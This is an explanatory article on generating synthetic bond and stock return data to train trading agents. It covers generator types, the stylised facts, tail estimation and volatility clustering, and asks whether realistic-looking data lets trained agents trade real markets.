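# Synthetic bond data for training trading agents: does statistical realism carry over to real markets?

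## Bonds, generated data and trading agents

Synthetic bond data are artificial series of bond prices or yields. Researchers fit a model, called a generator, to real market history and use it to produce new series that resemble that history. They then use these series to train trading agents, which are programs that use market information to decide whether to buy, sell or hold. Synthetic data are useful because there is only one fairly short record of real bond markets, while a generator can produce thousands of decades of artificial data. Researchers usually judge the series against stylised facts, which are statistical regularities found in the returns of many assets, markets and periods. It is less clear whether an agent trained on realistic-looking series can trade real bonds.

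### Price, yield and duration

A bond is a loan that investors can resell. The borrower, usually a government or a company, promises to make fixed interest payments (the coupons) and to repay the face value on a set date (the maturity). Until then, the bond trades at whatever price buyers will pay. Its yield is the annual rate of return a buyer earns at that price if they hold the bond to maturity and the borrower pays in full. Because the promised payments are fixed, the yield rises when the price falls, and vice versa.

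The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor bulletin *Interest rate risk* describes a ten-year Treasury bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 3% coupon, which sells for $1,000 when market interest rates are 3%. A year later, with nine years left, the bond is worth about $925 if market rates have risen to 4%, or about $1,082 if they have fallen to 2%.

Duration measures how strongly a bond's price responds to its yield. The rule of thumb is

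percentage price change ≈ −duration × change in yield (in percentage points),

so that, in the illustration from FINRA's *Brush Up on Bonds*, a bond with a duration of 10 loses about 10% of its price when rates rise by one point. The Treasury bond above, with nine years left and a 3% yield, has a duration of about 7.84. For a rise to 4% the rule therefore gives a loss of 7.8% and a price of $922, against the true $925. For a fall to 2% it gives $1,078, against the true $1,082. The rule comes out slightly too low both times because the real relation between price and yield is a curve, and duration is the slope of that curve at one point. For the small moves of an ordinary month the difference hardly matters. Duration is higher for bonds with long maturities and low coupons, where more of the money arrives late.

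The same rule lets a researcher convert between yields and returns, where a return is the relative change in an asset's price over one period. A bondholder's monthly return is roughly a twelfth of the annual yield, minus duration times the month's change in yield. A generator can therefore produce only yields, and the researcher can calculate returns from them, but any errors in the yields carry over. For the nine-year Treasury bond, an error of 0.1 percentage points in a generated yield change causes an error of about 0.8 percentage points in the month's return.

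### One short history

Ten years of monthly data contain 120 points. An event with a 1% chance each month should occur about once on average in that period, and may well not occur at all. Daily prices raise the count to roughly 2,500 points, but they cover the same decade, with the same central bank decisions and one or two crises.

Longer records exist, and *International Financial Markets Through 150 Years* (2025) uses 150 years of data, including 10-year government bonds. But a market's past is a single realisation of the process that produces prices, and nobody can rerun the 1970s to see where else yields might have gone. Old data may also belong to a different regime, meaning a period in which the rules generating returns stay roughly the same.

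Most recent trading agents contain a neural network in some form, and neural networks need far more examples than this. Jing and Tian (2019), in *Self-supervised Visual Feature Learning with Deep Neural Networks*, describe AlexNet, an early image-recognition network with 62.4 million adjustable parameters. Its developers trained it on 1.3 million images, but it was still prone to overfitting, or learning quirks of the training data that do not recur elsewhere. A trading network can be much smaller, but 120 months is a tiny training set for almost any network.

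### The stylised facts

The standard list of eleven regularities comes from *Empirical properties of asset returns* (Cont, 2001), a review of work on price changes in many kinds of market. Volatility, the extent to which returns fluctuate, appears in most of them.

1. Absence of autocorrelation: a return has almost no linear correlation with earlier returns, except over intervals of some 20 minutes or less.
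2. Fat tails: extreme returns occur far more often than a normal distribution allows.
3. Gain/loss asymmetry: stocks and stock indices suffer large slumps without equally large upward moves.
4. Aggregational Gaussianity: the longer the period over which one measures returns, the closer their distribution comes to the normal one.
5. Intermittency: at any timescale, irregular bursts of high variability interrupt the series.
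6. Volatility clustering: large price moves tend to follow large moves, of either sign, and small moves tend to follow small.
7. Conditional fat tails: after a correction for volatility clustering the tails are thinner, but still fat.
8. Slow decay: the correlation between the sizes of returns, ignoring their signs, fades only gradually as the gap in time grows.
9. Leverage effect: volatility tends to be high when returns are negative.
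10. Volume and volatility: trading volume and volatility rise and fall together.
11. Asymmetry in timescales: volatility measured over long intervals predicts volatility over short intervals better than the reverse.

The evidence behind the list came mainly from stocks, stock indices and currencies. In *Revisiting Cont's Stylized Facts for Modern Stock Markets*, Ratliff-Crain, Van Oort and colleagues (2023) trace the evidence for several entries to shares in the airline KLM, futures on the S&P 500 index, and the dollar's exchange rates with the yen, the mark and the Swiss franc. No single asset provided the evidence for all eleven facts. They tested all eleven on the same stocks, the thirty large US companies in the Dow Jones index, over five months in 2018 and 2019. They found conclusive evidence for eight and no support for the other three. The list is therefore better read as a set of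 strong tendencies, not all of which appear in every real series.

In a passage reproduced in Sewell's *Stylized Facts*, Cont describes the stylized facts as a common denominator across markets and acknowledges that this approach gains generality but loses precision. The facts are qualitative and may not distinguish one candidate model from another. Cont nevertheless found them so demanding in combination that "one has to go to great lengths to reproduce them with a model". Ratliff-Crain and colleagues mention a later simulated "speculation game" that reproduced ten of the eleven, missing only gain/loss asymmetry.

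None of the eleven facts on the list predicts whether the next price move will be up or down; those that predict anything predict the size of moves. The list also has no separate entry for regime changes, although *Diffusion Models in Finance* (Wang and Ventre, 2026) includes them with fat tails and volatility clustering among the features that make financial data hard to model. Researchers who generate bond data often want it to have all three features.

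### Four kinds of generator

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks with opposed goals, a generator and a discriminator. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a series, for example 24 monthly yields. The discriminator takes in a real or artificial series and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's accuracy and adjusting the generator so that its output gets a higher probability. Let D(x) be the probability assigned to a series x, and G(z) the series made from random numbers z. The discriminator's training raises the average of log D(x) over real series plus the average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over artificial ones, and the generator's training lowers it. Ideally, the artificial series end up matching the real ones so well that the discriminator assigns every series a probability of ½. Fat tails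 don't have to be specified in the model, because the discriminator can use any visible lack of them to identify artificial series. In practice, training can be unstable, and the generator may settle on a few types of series that pass as real and stop producing the rest. The number of real examples also overstates how much data is available, because 120 months contain 97 windows of 24 months, but nearly all of them overlap.

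In a variational autoencoder (VAE), an encoder network compresses each real series into a short code, say five numbers, with some random noise added. A decoder network then tries to rebuild the series from the code. Training minimises the rebuilding error plus a penalty that grows as the codes depart from a standard normal distribution. Because of this penalty, one can discard the encoder after training, draw five numbers from the normal distribution, and use the decoder to turn them into a new series. VAEs are usually easier to train than GANs, but their output is typically too smooth. A decoder that minimises squared error moves towards the average of all the series that fit a given code, and averaging removes jumps unless the modeller adds randomness back in.

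A diffusion model learns to remove noise. The modeller mixes a real series x₀ with random noise ε to get x = αx₀ + σε, where α shrinks and σ grows from one noise level to the next until almost nothing of the original remains. A neural network is trained to predict ε from the noisy series and the noise level. To generate a new series, the modeller starts from pure noise and repeatedly uses the network to subtract a little of the predicted noise until a clean series is left. A label for the market regime or the severity of a crash can steer every step. Wang and Ventre credit the method with stable training and diverse output, but name slow sampling as a recurrent bottleneck. Most of the work concerns stocks, and only one of some thirty representative papers in their survey's overview table generates yield curves (the yields of one issuer's bonds across maturities), for Japan.

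The block bootstrap is much older and needs no neural network. It cuts the real history into blocks of consecutive months, draws blocks at random, allowing repeats, and joins them end to end. With 120 months and blocks of 12, there are 109 possible blocks, and ten draws make a new decade. That allows more than 10²⁰ different decades, all built from the same 120 monthly changes. Each block keeps its internal patterns, such as clusters of large moves. But the joins break any dependence that lasts longer than a block, and no generated month can be more extreme than the worst month on record.

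### How a trading agent learns

Many trading agents learn through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each step the agent receives a state, which might hold the last twelve months of yields and its current position. It chooses an action (buy, sell or hold) and then gets a reward, typically the period's profit or loss after trading costs. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the first reward and γ, a number slightly below one, gives later rewards a little less weight.

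If the agent holds the nine-year Treasury bond for a month at a yield of 3%, and the yield rises by 0.25 points, the duration rule gives a price loss of 1.96%. The month's interest brings in 0.25%, so the reward is about −1.71%. The agent receives only this number, not a correct answer, and a single bad month might be due to luck. It therefore takes a great many months to distinguish good policies from lucky ones.

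*Synthetic Data Applications in Finance* (Potluru, Borrajo and colleagues, 2024), a survey from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, describes the formal version of this set-up, the Markov decision process. It assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. For bonds, the designer has to include enough recent history in the state to make that roughly true. Otherwise, the agent cannot tell a calm month in a calm year from a calm month in the middle of a crisis.

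An agent that trains only on real history replays the same 120 months thousands of times and may memorize specific events, such as a fall in yields in month 47. A generator prevents the agent from relying on this memorization by supplying a different decade on every run. It can also supply events that the record lacks. Wang and Ventre describe work by Choudhary and colleagues, who used a diffusion model to generate returns for the Dow Jones stocks with adjustable crash intensity. They added the artificial crashes to an agent's training to help its policy cope with real ones.

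Most of this work uses series produced in advance, which do not react to the agent's own trades. Simulators populated by many artificial traders, such as the ABIDES system that Potluru and colleagues discuss, let a strategy interact with the market. Leaving out this interaction probably matters little for a small investor in large government bond markets, but it may matter for a big one.

### Fidelity, utility and the stand-in task

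There are two different ways to grade generated data. The first is fidelity, which is how closely the data match real data on chosen statistics. Potluru and colleagues list general-purpose measures such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of real and artificial values. Measures of this kind ignore the order of the values. Randomly shuffling the months of a real series would destroy all volatility clustering, yet the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between the original and shuffled series would be zero, a perfect match. Researchers therefore also compare stylised facts when they grade financial series.

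Utility is how well a model trained on generated data performs a task on real data. The usual test is "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR), which uses only generated data for training and only real data for evaluation. A good result is evidence of transfer, meaning that performance carries over from synthetic to real data. A clean TSTR test needs real months that were not used to fit the generator, and with bonds, holding these back leaves little data for fitting. If researchers hold back the last three years of a ten-year monthly record, they have 84 points left to fit the generator.

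Fidelity and utility need not go together. Potluru and colleagues remark that a simulator can be useful without being highly accurate.

In machine learning, a pretext task is one that developers train a network on because data for it are plentiful, although their aim is to do well on a different, "downstream" task. Jing and Tian give the example of colouring in grey photographs. Any colour photograph supplies both the grey version and the correct answer, so no human has to label anything, and a network that does the task well must have learned a lot about objects and textures. Developers then fine-tune the network on the downstream task, for which they may have only a few labelled images.

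Trading on generated bond prices is a pretext in this broad sense, but the parallel is loose. In the photograph case, the model practises an artificial exercise on real pictures, whereas a bond-trading agent uses artificial data to practise the task it will later perform. Image researchers also continue training on real examples of the downstream task, and usually carry over only the general features from the network's first layers. A strict TSTR test carries over the whole policy, with no further training.

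### The argument for training on realistic data

*Get Real* (2019) catalogues realism measures for stock market simulators, out of concern that trading policies validated in simulation may not be robust because the simulations lack fidelity. The obvious remedy is to make the simulated market reproduce the stylised facts of a real one. This would produce agents that can trade real bonds only if three premises hold.

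1. The generator reproduces the stylised facts. This is a claim about fidelity, and anyone with both sets of series can check it by computing the same statistics on each.
2. Those facts contain what a trading decision depends on. Whether to hold a bond this month may turn on the likely direction of yields, the risk of a large loss, the interest earned while waiting, or the cost of getting out. The premise is that a series with the right stylised facts will also be right about these.
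3. A policy that does well on such data does well on real prices. This is a claim about transfer, and it could fail even if the other two premises held. A generated series can contain accidental patterns that no real market shares, and reinforcement learning will exploit any pattern that pays. Testing the premise takes real prices that neither the generator nor the agent has met before.

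## Fat tails

Fat tails are hard to generate and perhaps harder to measure, although they look like the easiest stylised fact to check because one only has to count the large moves. Nearly all the evidence comes from stocks, not bonds.

### Tail exponent and tail index

A distribution has a power-law tail if, for large x,

P(|return| > x) ≈ C·x^(−α),

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. With α = 3, doubling x divides the probability by 2³, so moves of 10% are an eighth as common as moves of 5%, and moves of 20% are an eighth as common again. The exponent also determines which averages exist: the average of |return|^k is finite only if k is less than α.

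Extreme value theory looks instead at the excess z over a high threshold. For a broad class of distributions, as the threshold rises, the excess comes to follow the generalised Pareto distribution,

P(excess > z) = (1 + ξz/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale and ξ is the tail index. For a power law, ξ = 1/α. A normal distribution has ξ = 0, in which case the formula becomes e^(−z/σ), and a negative ξ means that the tail stops at some maximum. The vocabulary is a mess. Pachebat (2026), in *Tail Annealing for Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching*, uses "tail index" for α, while Kim, Choi and Kim (2025), in *A diffusion-based generative model for financial time series via geometric Brownian motion*, define their exponent through the density, which makes it larger by one.

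For stock indices, α seems to be around three. *Retained hidden excess generates memory in price-limited markets* (2026) fits a Student t distribution, a bell curve with power-law tails, to the daily returns of 13 indices between 1990 and 2026. The distribution's degrees of freedom equal its tail exponent, and the estimates range from 2.41 to 3.99, with a mean of 3.15. The fits use every day's return, so ordinary days influence the estimates as well as extreme ones.

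### A move of five standard deviations

If daily returns are normally distributed, a move of more than five standard deviations in either direction has a probability of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷. With 252 trading days a year, that is about once in 7,000 years.

A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has a variance of 3, so dividing by √3 gives it a variance of one. The probability of a move beyond k standard deviations is then

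1 − (2/π)·(arctan k + k/(1 + k²)).

The probability is 0.0032 for k = 5, or one day in 309, about once every 15 months. For k = 10 it is 0.00042, or about once every nine and a half years. The probability falls by a factor of 7.7 from k = 5 to k = 10, close to the factor of 8 that an exact power law would give.

The two distributions have the same variance, so a market that follows the Student t has more extreme days than a normal one but smaller moves most of the time. About 18% of its days lie beyond one standard deviation, compared with about 32% under the normal distribution.

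### Kurtosis and skewness

Researchers often report kurtosis as a measure of fat tails. It is the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, and it equals 3 for a normal distribution. But high kurtosis does not require a fat tail. An asset whose price doesn't change on 99% of days, and is equally likely to rise or fall by exactly 1% on the rest, has a kurtosis of 100 even though it never moves more than 1%. Also, if the tail exponent α is 4 or less, the true kurtosis is infinite, and the sample kurtosis depends mostly on the few largest observations.

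*Financial Tail Risk Beyond Lipschitz Continuity via Semi-Discrete Optimal Transport* (Engel, Lee and Stillman, 2026) shows how much kurtosis can depend on data cleaning. The raw daily returns of S&P 500 stocks had a kurtosis of about 69,000, much of it due to faulty records of delisted shares. Removing moves above 95% reduced it to 88. Lowering the cut-off to 50% removed only 263 more returns but reduced the kurtosis to 34.

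Skewness, the asymmetry between gains and losses, is separate from tail fatness. The Student t distribution, for example, is symmetric but has fat tails. A corporate bond that usually pays a little and occasionally defaults has skewed returns, whatever their tail exponent.

### Estimating the tail

The Hill estimator uses only the k largest moves. Sort the absolute returns from largest to smallest as X₁, X₂ and so on. Then

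1/α ≈ (1/k)·[ln(X₁/Xₖ₊₁) + … + ln(Xₖ/Xₖ₊₁)].

Suppose the six largest daily moves are 8%, 6%, 5%, 4.5%, 4.2% and 4%. With k = 5, the logarithms of the ratios of the five largest moves to the sixth average 0.298, so α is about 3.4. Changing only the largest day's move, from 8% to 16%, would lower the estimate to 2.3.

The peaks-over-threshold method fits the generalised Pareto distribution to all excesses over a chosen threshold, usually by maximum likelihood. It estimates ξ and σ together and can return a ξ of zero or less, whereas the Hill estimator assumes a power law, and so a positive ξ. This flexibility makes the estimate noisier. Both methods require the user to choose where the tail begins. A low threshold includes ordinary days that follow a different pattern, while a high one leaves very few points.

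### Why generators miss tails

One obstacle is mathematical. A neural generator passes random noise through layers that each stretch their input by a limited amount, so the network as a whole has a bounded slope (it is "Lipschitz"). That is, there is some number L such that changing the noise by one unit changes the output by at most L. With a single normal noise variable, the argument runs as follows:

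1. Noise at a distance |z| from zero produces an output at most L|z| away from the output at zero.
2. A very large output x therefore requires noise of roughly x/L or more.
3. The probability of such noise shrinks about as fast as exp(−x²/2L²).
4. For any finite L, this eventually falls below C·x^(−α).

*Copula & Marginal Flows* (2019) contains an early version of the theorem that a bounded-slope generator cannot have heavier tails than its noise, apart from shifting and rescaling. In *Pareto GAN* (2021), Huster, Cohen and colleagues prove a sharper result for normal noise and networks made of finitely many linear pieces, which covers many standard designs. The output is either bounded above or has an upper tail of normal shape, with ξ = 0, because far enough out the network is on its last linear piece and can only scale and shift the noise. Bounded noise is worse, because the output is then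 bounded too. When Huster and colleagues trained a GAN with uniform noise on very fat-tailed data, every value it generated lay between −15 and 15. *On some theoretical limitations of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) uses extreme value theory to prove that GANs with normal noise cannot generate heavy tails.

The theorem concerns only what happens as x goes to infinity. To reproduce the Student t distribution above, a network must turn noise of 2.9 into a move of five standard deviations, noise of 3.5 into a move of ten, and noise of 4.0 into a move of twenty. This requires a slope of about 9 over the first interval and 20 over the second, and the required slope keeps growing. But noise beyond 4 occurs only once in 16,000 draws, so a steep network with a finite slope could match every move that anyone is likely to check. Engel and colleagues attribute the failures of neural generators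 to bounded slopes, but they concede that the theorem matters little at the quantiles where risk is measured.

Their own experiment supports the concession. They drew training data from a jump model calibrated to S&P 500 stocks and measured the ratio of generated to true moves beyond four standard deviations. The ratio was 1.08 for flow matching, a relative of diffusion, and 1.04 for a diffusion model. A Wasserstein GAN, which trains on a distance between distributions instead of real-or-fake probabilities, averaged 0.44, with large differences between runs. All three generators have bounded slopes, so something else must explain the GAN's lower ratio. On much more extreme data, with a kurtosis of 1,679, the diffusion model produced 35 times too many such moves. Even those data have no power-law tail, since every moment of the jump model is finite.

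A more ordinary problem is that extremes are scarce. If returns follow the Student t distribution above, ten years of daily data contain about eight moves beyond five standard deviations and one beyond ten. Networks usually learn from small batches, and 44% of batches of 256 days would contain no move beyond five standard deviations. Some developers also limit extremes deliberately. Takahashi and Mizuno (2024), in *Generation of synthetic financial time series by diffusion models*, clip outliers to ten standard deviations because outliers make training less efficient. In the S&P 500 data of Engel and colleagues, clipping at the 99.9th percentile reduced the kurtosis to 10.6.

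The usual distance measures barely change when a tail is missing. Suppose a generator matches the Student t distribution perfectly but cuts off every move at five standard deviations. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic between real and generated returns is only 0.0016. With 2,500 observations in each sample, the test rejects a match at the 5% level only if the statistic exceeds about 0.038. Engel and colleagues found the same problem with energy distance, which compares the typical distance between real and generated values with the distances within each set. They trained eight methods on the jump model and compared the output with real S&P 500 returns. The method with the best energy distance, a continuous normalizing flow, produced about 1% of the right number of four-standard-deviation moves. Its estimate of the average loss in the worst 1% of cases was off by 62.9%.

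### Remedies

The most direct remedy is to use noise that already has a fat tail. Huster and colleagues estimate the tail index ξ from the data and feed the generator generalised Pareto noise with that index. They measure tail error as the area between the real and generated tail curves on logarithmic axes. Replacing normal noise with Pareto noise reduced the error from 59.5 to 21.1 on intervals between keystrokes and from 8.6 to 4.5 on Wikipedia page views. Their generator also had the smallest tail error on daily changes in S&P 500 stocks.

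However, fat-tailed noise can destabilise training. In a test with 1,000 dimensions and extremely fat tails, Huster and colleagues measured an error of 132 with normal noise and 197 with Pareto noise. The error fell to 28 only when they combined Pareto noise with a training objective that shrinks large distances. Part of the problem was that ordinary energy distance is infinite when the average is infinite (ξ of 1 or more). Stock returns have a ξ near one third, so they should cause less trouble.

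Another option is to compress the data before training and reverse the compression afterwards. Pachebat replaces x with sign(x)·log(1 + |x|), which turns 5, 10 and 20 into 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0, then trains a flow-matching model on the compressed values and expands its output. On artificial data with exponents between 1.5 and 2.5, the model's median error in estimating the average loss in the worst 1% of cases was 20% to 27%, depending on the number of dimensions. A comparison model with fat-tailed noise had errors of 42% to 71%.

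Pachebat presents this transform as a way around the bounded-slope theorem, but that claim is only partly right. Huster and colleagues point out that exponentiating the output of a network with normal noise gives a lognormal tail, which still has ξ = 0. The transform does make the target easier to approximate, because on the logarithmic scale the required slope grows only in proportion to the noise, roughly as z/α. A network can therefore follow the tail much further out. It is hard to tell how much the transform itself contributes, because the main benchmark has no flow-matching model trained on untransformed data. The method's advantage also disappears on real returns. On data for five US industry portfolios from 1963 to 2023, with a tail exponent of about 3.7, it roughly matched the best rival, which used fat-tailed noise.

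*Tail-GAN* trains its generator to reproduce two measures of tail risk, Value-at-Risk and expected shortfall. Value-at-Risk at the 5% level is the loss that a portfolio exceeds in the worst 5% of cases, and expected shortfall is the average loss in those cases. No scoring rule rewards accurate estimates of expected shortfall alone, but suitable rules exist for the two measures together. Tail-GAN applies a set of trading strategies to each batch of generated prices, and its discriminator estimates both measures from the resulting profits and losses. Training adjusts the generator so that these estimates score better against real outcomes. On new data from five simulated assets, the average error of the two measures was 4.6%. A Wasserstein GAN and versions of Tail-GAN trained without strategies that trade over time did worse.

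*Risk Management with Feature-Enriched Generative Adversarial Networks (FE-GAN)* (2024) found a smaller benefit in a separate comparison. Forty Tail-GAN models came within 0.15 of the correct expected shortfall, compared with 0.17 for the Wasserstein GAN. The two were about equal on Value-at-Risk.

Both tests also use the 5% level, which is a weak check for fat tails. Expected shortfall at that level is 2.06 standard deviations for a normal distribution and 2.24 for the Student t with three degrees of freedom. At the 1% level the difference is much clearer, at 2.67 and 4.04. A realistic tail is also not enough by itself. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) notes that many risk measures depend on the whole distribution. The Stylized Facts Alignment GAN takes a broader approach by including several stylised facts in its training objective.

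Engel and colleagues remove the bound on the slope. Their method divides the noise space into equally probable cells, one per observation, and lets the output jump at the boundaries between them. It produced 85% to 93% of the correct number of four-deviation moves at every level of severity. But it creates new points by interpolating between observed ones, so, like the block bootstrap, it cannot generate a move larger than the largest on record.

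### Diffusion models in 2025 and 2026

Standard diffusion models start from normal noise, and the bounded-slope argument applies to them if each denoising step has a bounded slope. *Learning to Simulate from Heavy-Tailed Distribution via Diffusion Model* shows theoretically that existing diffusion models have trouble with heavy tails in both training and generation.

Kim and colleagues add noise in proportion to the price, and they report more realistic fat tails than those from conventional diffusion models. In log-prices, however, this is ordinary normal noise with growing variance, so it does not produce a power-law tail.

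Others replace the normal noise with Student t noise, which is normal noise with a random scale. *Denoising Subordinated Probabilistic Models* (2026) casts doubt on the usual explanation for why this helps, which is that the fat tail of the noise carries over to the output. Whether it does depends on what information the model conditions on, and in some set-ups it does not. Any benefit in those set-ups must come from how the noise affects learning. Student t noise also uses a single random scale for each whole sample, so it cannot itself produce volatility clustering.

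Masi, Coletta and Bartolini (2026), in *High-Quality Synthetic Financial Time-Series using a GAN-Diffusion Framework*, use part of a trained GAN to steer a diffusion model. They report that their approach captures the known stylised facts of stocks, but say that reproducing all of them remains an open challenge for many general-purpose models.

### The error band

None of these methods can add information about extremes that is missing from the record. If the tail is an exact power law and the observations are independent, the Hill estimate of α has a standard error of about α/√k. For peaks over threshold, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k. The table shows 95% ranges for an estimate of α = 3 (so ξ = 0.33), with the largest 5% of moves as the tail. The last column gives the size of a one-in-1,000 move implied by the Hill range, as a multiple of the 5% threshold.

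| Observations | Extremes used | Hill range for α | Peaks-over-threshold range for ξ | One-in-1,000 move |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| 120 (ten years, monthly) | 6 | 1.1 to 5.8 | −0.7 to 1.4 | 2 to 35 times |
| 5,000 (twenty years, daily) | 250 | 2.6 to 3.4 | 0.17 to 0.50 | 3.2 to 4.4 times |

120 observations give almost no information about the tail. The range for ξ, a crude approximation with only six points, includes both a tail that stops at a maximum and one so fat that the average return does not exist. With 5,000 observations the Hill range is usable, but the peaks-over-threshold range still corresponds to an α anywhere from 2 to 6. The real ranges are wider, because extremes cluster, so 250 of them contain less information than 250 independent ones.

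The remedies are subject to the same uncertainty. Pareto GAN requires an estimate of ξ before training starts. Pachebat calls such estimates "notoriously unstable" and uses the Hill estimate only to decide whether to transform a variable, doing so when the estimated α is below 4. This rule worked well on artificial data with exponents of about 2 and 6. Stock returns, at around 3.7, are close to the cut-off, and with 120 observations the decision would be little better than a guess. A developer could instead use the stock indices' exponent of three, but the tail of the generated bond data would then be an assumption.

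A longer record narrows the band only if the tail stays the same. Engel and colleagues trained their generators on S&P 500 stocks from 1962 to 2004 and tested them on 2005 to 2026. Even a simple bootstrap, which redraws the old returns unchanged, produced only 38% of the three-standard-deviation moves that occurred in the later period. Across all methods, the error in the average loss in the worst 1% of cases ranged from 38% to 82%.

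## Volatility clustering

Volatility clustering, the tendency of large moves to occur close together, depends on the order of returns, which an estimate of the tail ignores. An agent that has just traded through a turbulent week needs to know whether another is likely, and it cannot infer that from the tail exponent.

The usual measure is the autocorrelation of absolute returns,

ρ(k) = corr(|r_t|, |r_{t+k}|),

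which compares the size of one day's return with the size of the return k days later. Squared returns work much the same way. In real markets the returns themselves have almost no autocorrelation, while ρ(k) is positive and falls slowly. Kim and colleagues describe the decline as roughly k^(−b), with b between 0.1 and 0.5. If b is 0.3, the correlation at a lag of 100 days is still a quarter of its value at one day.

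### GARCH

The standard statistical model of clustering is GARCH, short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity, which Tim Bollerslev published in 1986. Its simplest version, GARCH(1,1), has two equations:

r_t = σ_t·ε_t

σ_t² = ω + α·r²_{t−1} + β·σ²_{t−1}

Here ε_t is a random shock with mean 0 and variance 1, σ_t is the day's volatility, and ω, α and β are constants. The direction of each return is unpredictable, but its likely size depends on the previous day's squared return and variance. If α + β is below 1, the variance tends to return to a long-run level of ω/(1 − α − β).

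With α = 0.08, β = 0.90, ω = 0.02 and returns in percent, the long-run variance is 1, so volatility is normally 1% a day. If the price falls by 5% on a day of normal volatility, the next day's variance is 0.02 + 0.08 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 2.92, which is a volatility of 1.7%. The expected excess over the long-run variance is then multiplied by α + β = 0.98 each day, so it halves in ln 0.5/ln 0.98, or about 34, trading days.

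With normal shocks, the kurtosis of the returns is

3·(1 − (α + β)²)/(1 − (α + β)² − 2α²),

or about 4.4 in this example, compared with 3 for a normal distribution. Clustering alone therefore produces some fat-tailedness, because a mixture of calm and turbulent days contains more extremes than a steady series with the same variance. It rarely produces enough. The daily returns of the S&P 500 between 2011 and 2025 had a kurtosis of about 18, according to He and Rachev (2025), in *Long-Range Dependence in Financial Markets*. Modellers often replace the normal shocks with Student t shocks for this reason.

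### Long memory and the leverage effect

In the GARCH example, the autocorrelation of squared returns is 0.21 at a lag of one day and shrinks by 2% with each further day. A power law with b = 0.3 and the same starting value falls faster at first but is higher after about three months. At 250 days it is 0.04, while the GARCH value is 0.001. A series has long memory if its autocorrelations decline like a power law, so slowly that their sum over all lags is infinite. GARCH(1,1) therefore produces volatility clustering without long memory.

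He and Rachev looked for long memory in three stock indices, three crop funds and three energy funds, using data from 3,319 trading days. They fitted an extension of GARCH with a memory parameter d, which is zero when the effect of old shocks fades exponentially and positive when it fades as a power law. The estimates of d for volatility ran from 0.38 for wheat to 0.89 for oil, all clearly above zero. The matching parameter for returns was close to zero for most of the assets. The cause of the slow fading in volatility is less certain, because occasional switches between calm and turbulent regimes can produce a similar pattern.

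The leverage effect is the tendency of falls to raise later volatility more than equally large rises do. Researchers usually measure it by averaging the product of one day's return and the squared return k days later, which is negative when the effect is present. GARCH(1,1) cannot produce the effect because it computes variance from squared returns, which have lost their sign. A variant, GJR-GARCH, adds the term γ·r²_{t−1} to the variance on days that follow a fall. The autocorrelation of absolute returns, ρ(k), cannot detect the effect, because randomizing the sign of each return removes the effect but leaves ρ(k) unchanged.

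### Why generators lose it

Many neural generators learn from short windows of data. *Evaluating generative models for synthetic financial data* (Hounwanou, Ntakirutimana and Gaba, 2025) cuts the daily history of the S&P 500 into overlapping 30-day windows. *On the Constrained Time-Series Generation Problem* (2023) compares generators on series of 36 steps and checks long-range dependence only at lags of one to six days. In the GARCH example, the correlation at a lag of 30 days is still 0.11, more than half its value at one day. Days in the same 30-day window are at most 29 days apart, so training on such windows gives the generator no direct evidence of the correlation at 30 days.

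The user then has to join the generated windows to get a longer series. If the windows are independent and n days long, two days that are k days apart fall in the same window only a fraction 1 − k/n of the time. The correlation shrinks by that factor, so it is halved at a lag of n/2 and zero at a lag of n. Masi and colleagues point out that TimeGAN, a widely used GAN for time series, outputs such short windows and has no natural way to join them.

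A neural generator that continues a series from its recent past could in principle produce volatility clustering that lasts longer than its window, if it has learned to infer the current volatility accurately. GARCH(1,1) passes only one variance and one return from each day to the next, yet its shocks have a half-life of 34 days.

Longer windows also leave fewer training examples. Kim and colleagues used windows of 2,048 trading days, about eight years, starting a new one every 400 days. They could do this because they had more than 40 years of prices for many stocks. A ten-year daily record of one bond would yield two such windows.

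Another cause is the averaging that makes VAE output too smooth. The sign of a large return is nearly unpredictable, so large rises and falls cancel in the decoder's average, which removes most of the burst in volatility. In the comparison by Hounwanou and colleagues, the VAE's returns had 30% less variance than the real ones and a kurtosis of 3.18, compared with 5.62 in the real data.

Diffusion models can have a milder form of the same problem. At high noise levels, a burst of volatility is hard to distinguish from the added noise, so the network's best prediction is again an average. The later denoising steps then have to restore the burst. Kim and colleagues suggest that the standard ways of adding noise make the sizes of returns too uniform.

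### Designs with a longer reach

A convolutional network combines each point with others at fixed distances. In a dilated network, those distances grow from layer to layer. If each of seven layers combines two points, with gaps of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, each final output draws on 128 consecutive steps. Quant GAN, a GAN designed for financial returns, and the generator built by Masi and colleagues both use dilated convolutions.

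Attention compares every step in a window directly with every other step, so it can connect two days a year apart as easily as two adjacent days. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the window's length, so a window of 2,048 days requires about 4.2 million in each layer.

A diffusion model denoises the whole window at once, and how far back in time it can capture dependence is determined by the denoising network. Kim and colleagues use both convolution and attention. Takahashi and Mizuno instead apply a wavelet transform, which splits a day of one-minute returns into slow and fast components, and arrange these as an image. The slow components fill the top rows, where a few distinct values are enough to represent a pattern that lasts for hours.

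None of these designs connects one window with the next. Masi and colleagues connect them by feeding the last part of each generated window back in as the start of the next. They produced 9,360 consecutive minutes, or 24 trading days, and their plots show volatility correlated from day to day, much as in the real stocks.

### Measured results

He and Rachev tested several generators, including GARCH, on the same nine assets and measured the average error in ρ(k) over lags of 1 to 20 days. Independent normal noise, which has no clustering, had an error of 0.163. Quant GAN was only slightly better at 0.152, while a fitted GARCH model had an error of 0.060. A block bootstrap with 20-day blocks had an error of 0.097, close to the roughly 0.09 that the joining rule above implies.

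Quant GAN nevertheless matched the overall distribution of returns better than GARCH. The test may be somewhat unfair to Quant GAN, because He and Rachev used its default settings and, for each asset, scored only the one path out of 10,000 whose prices came closest to the real ones.

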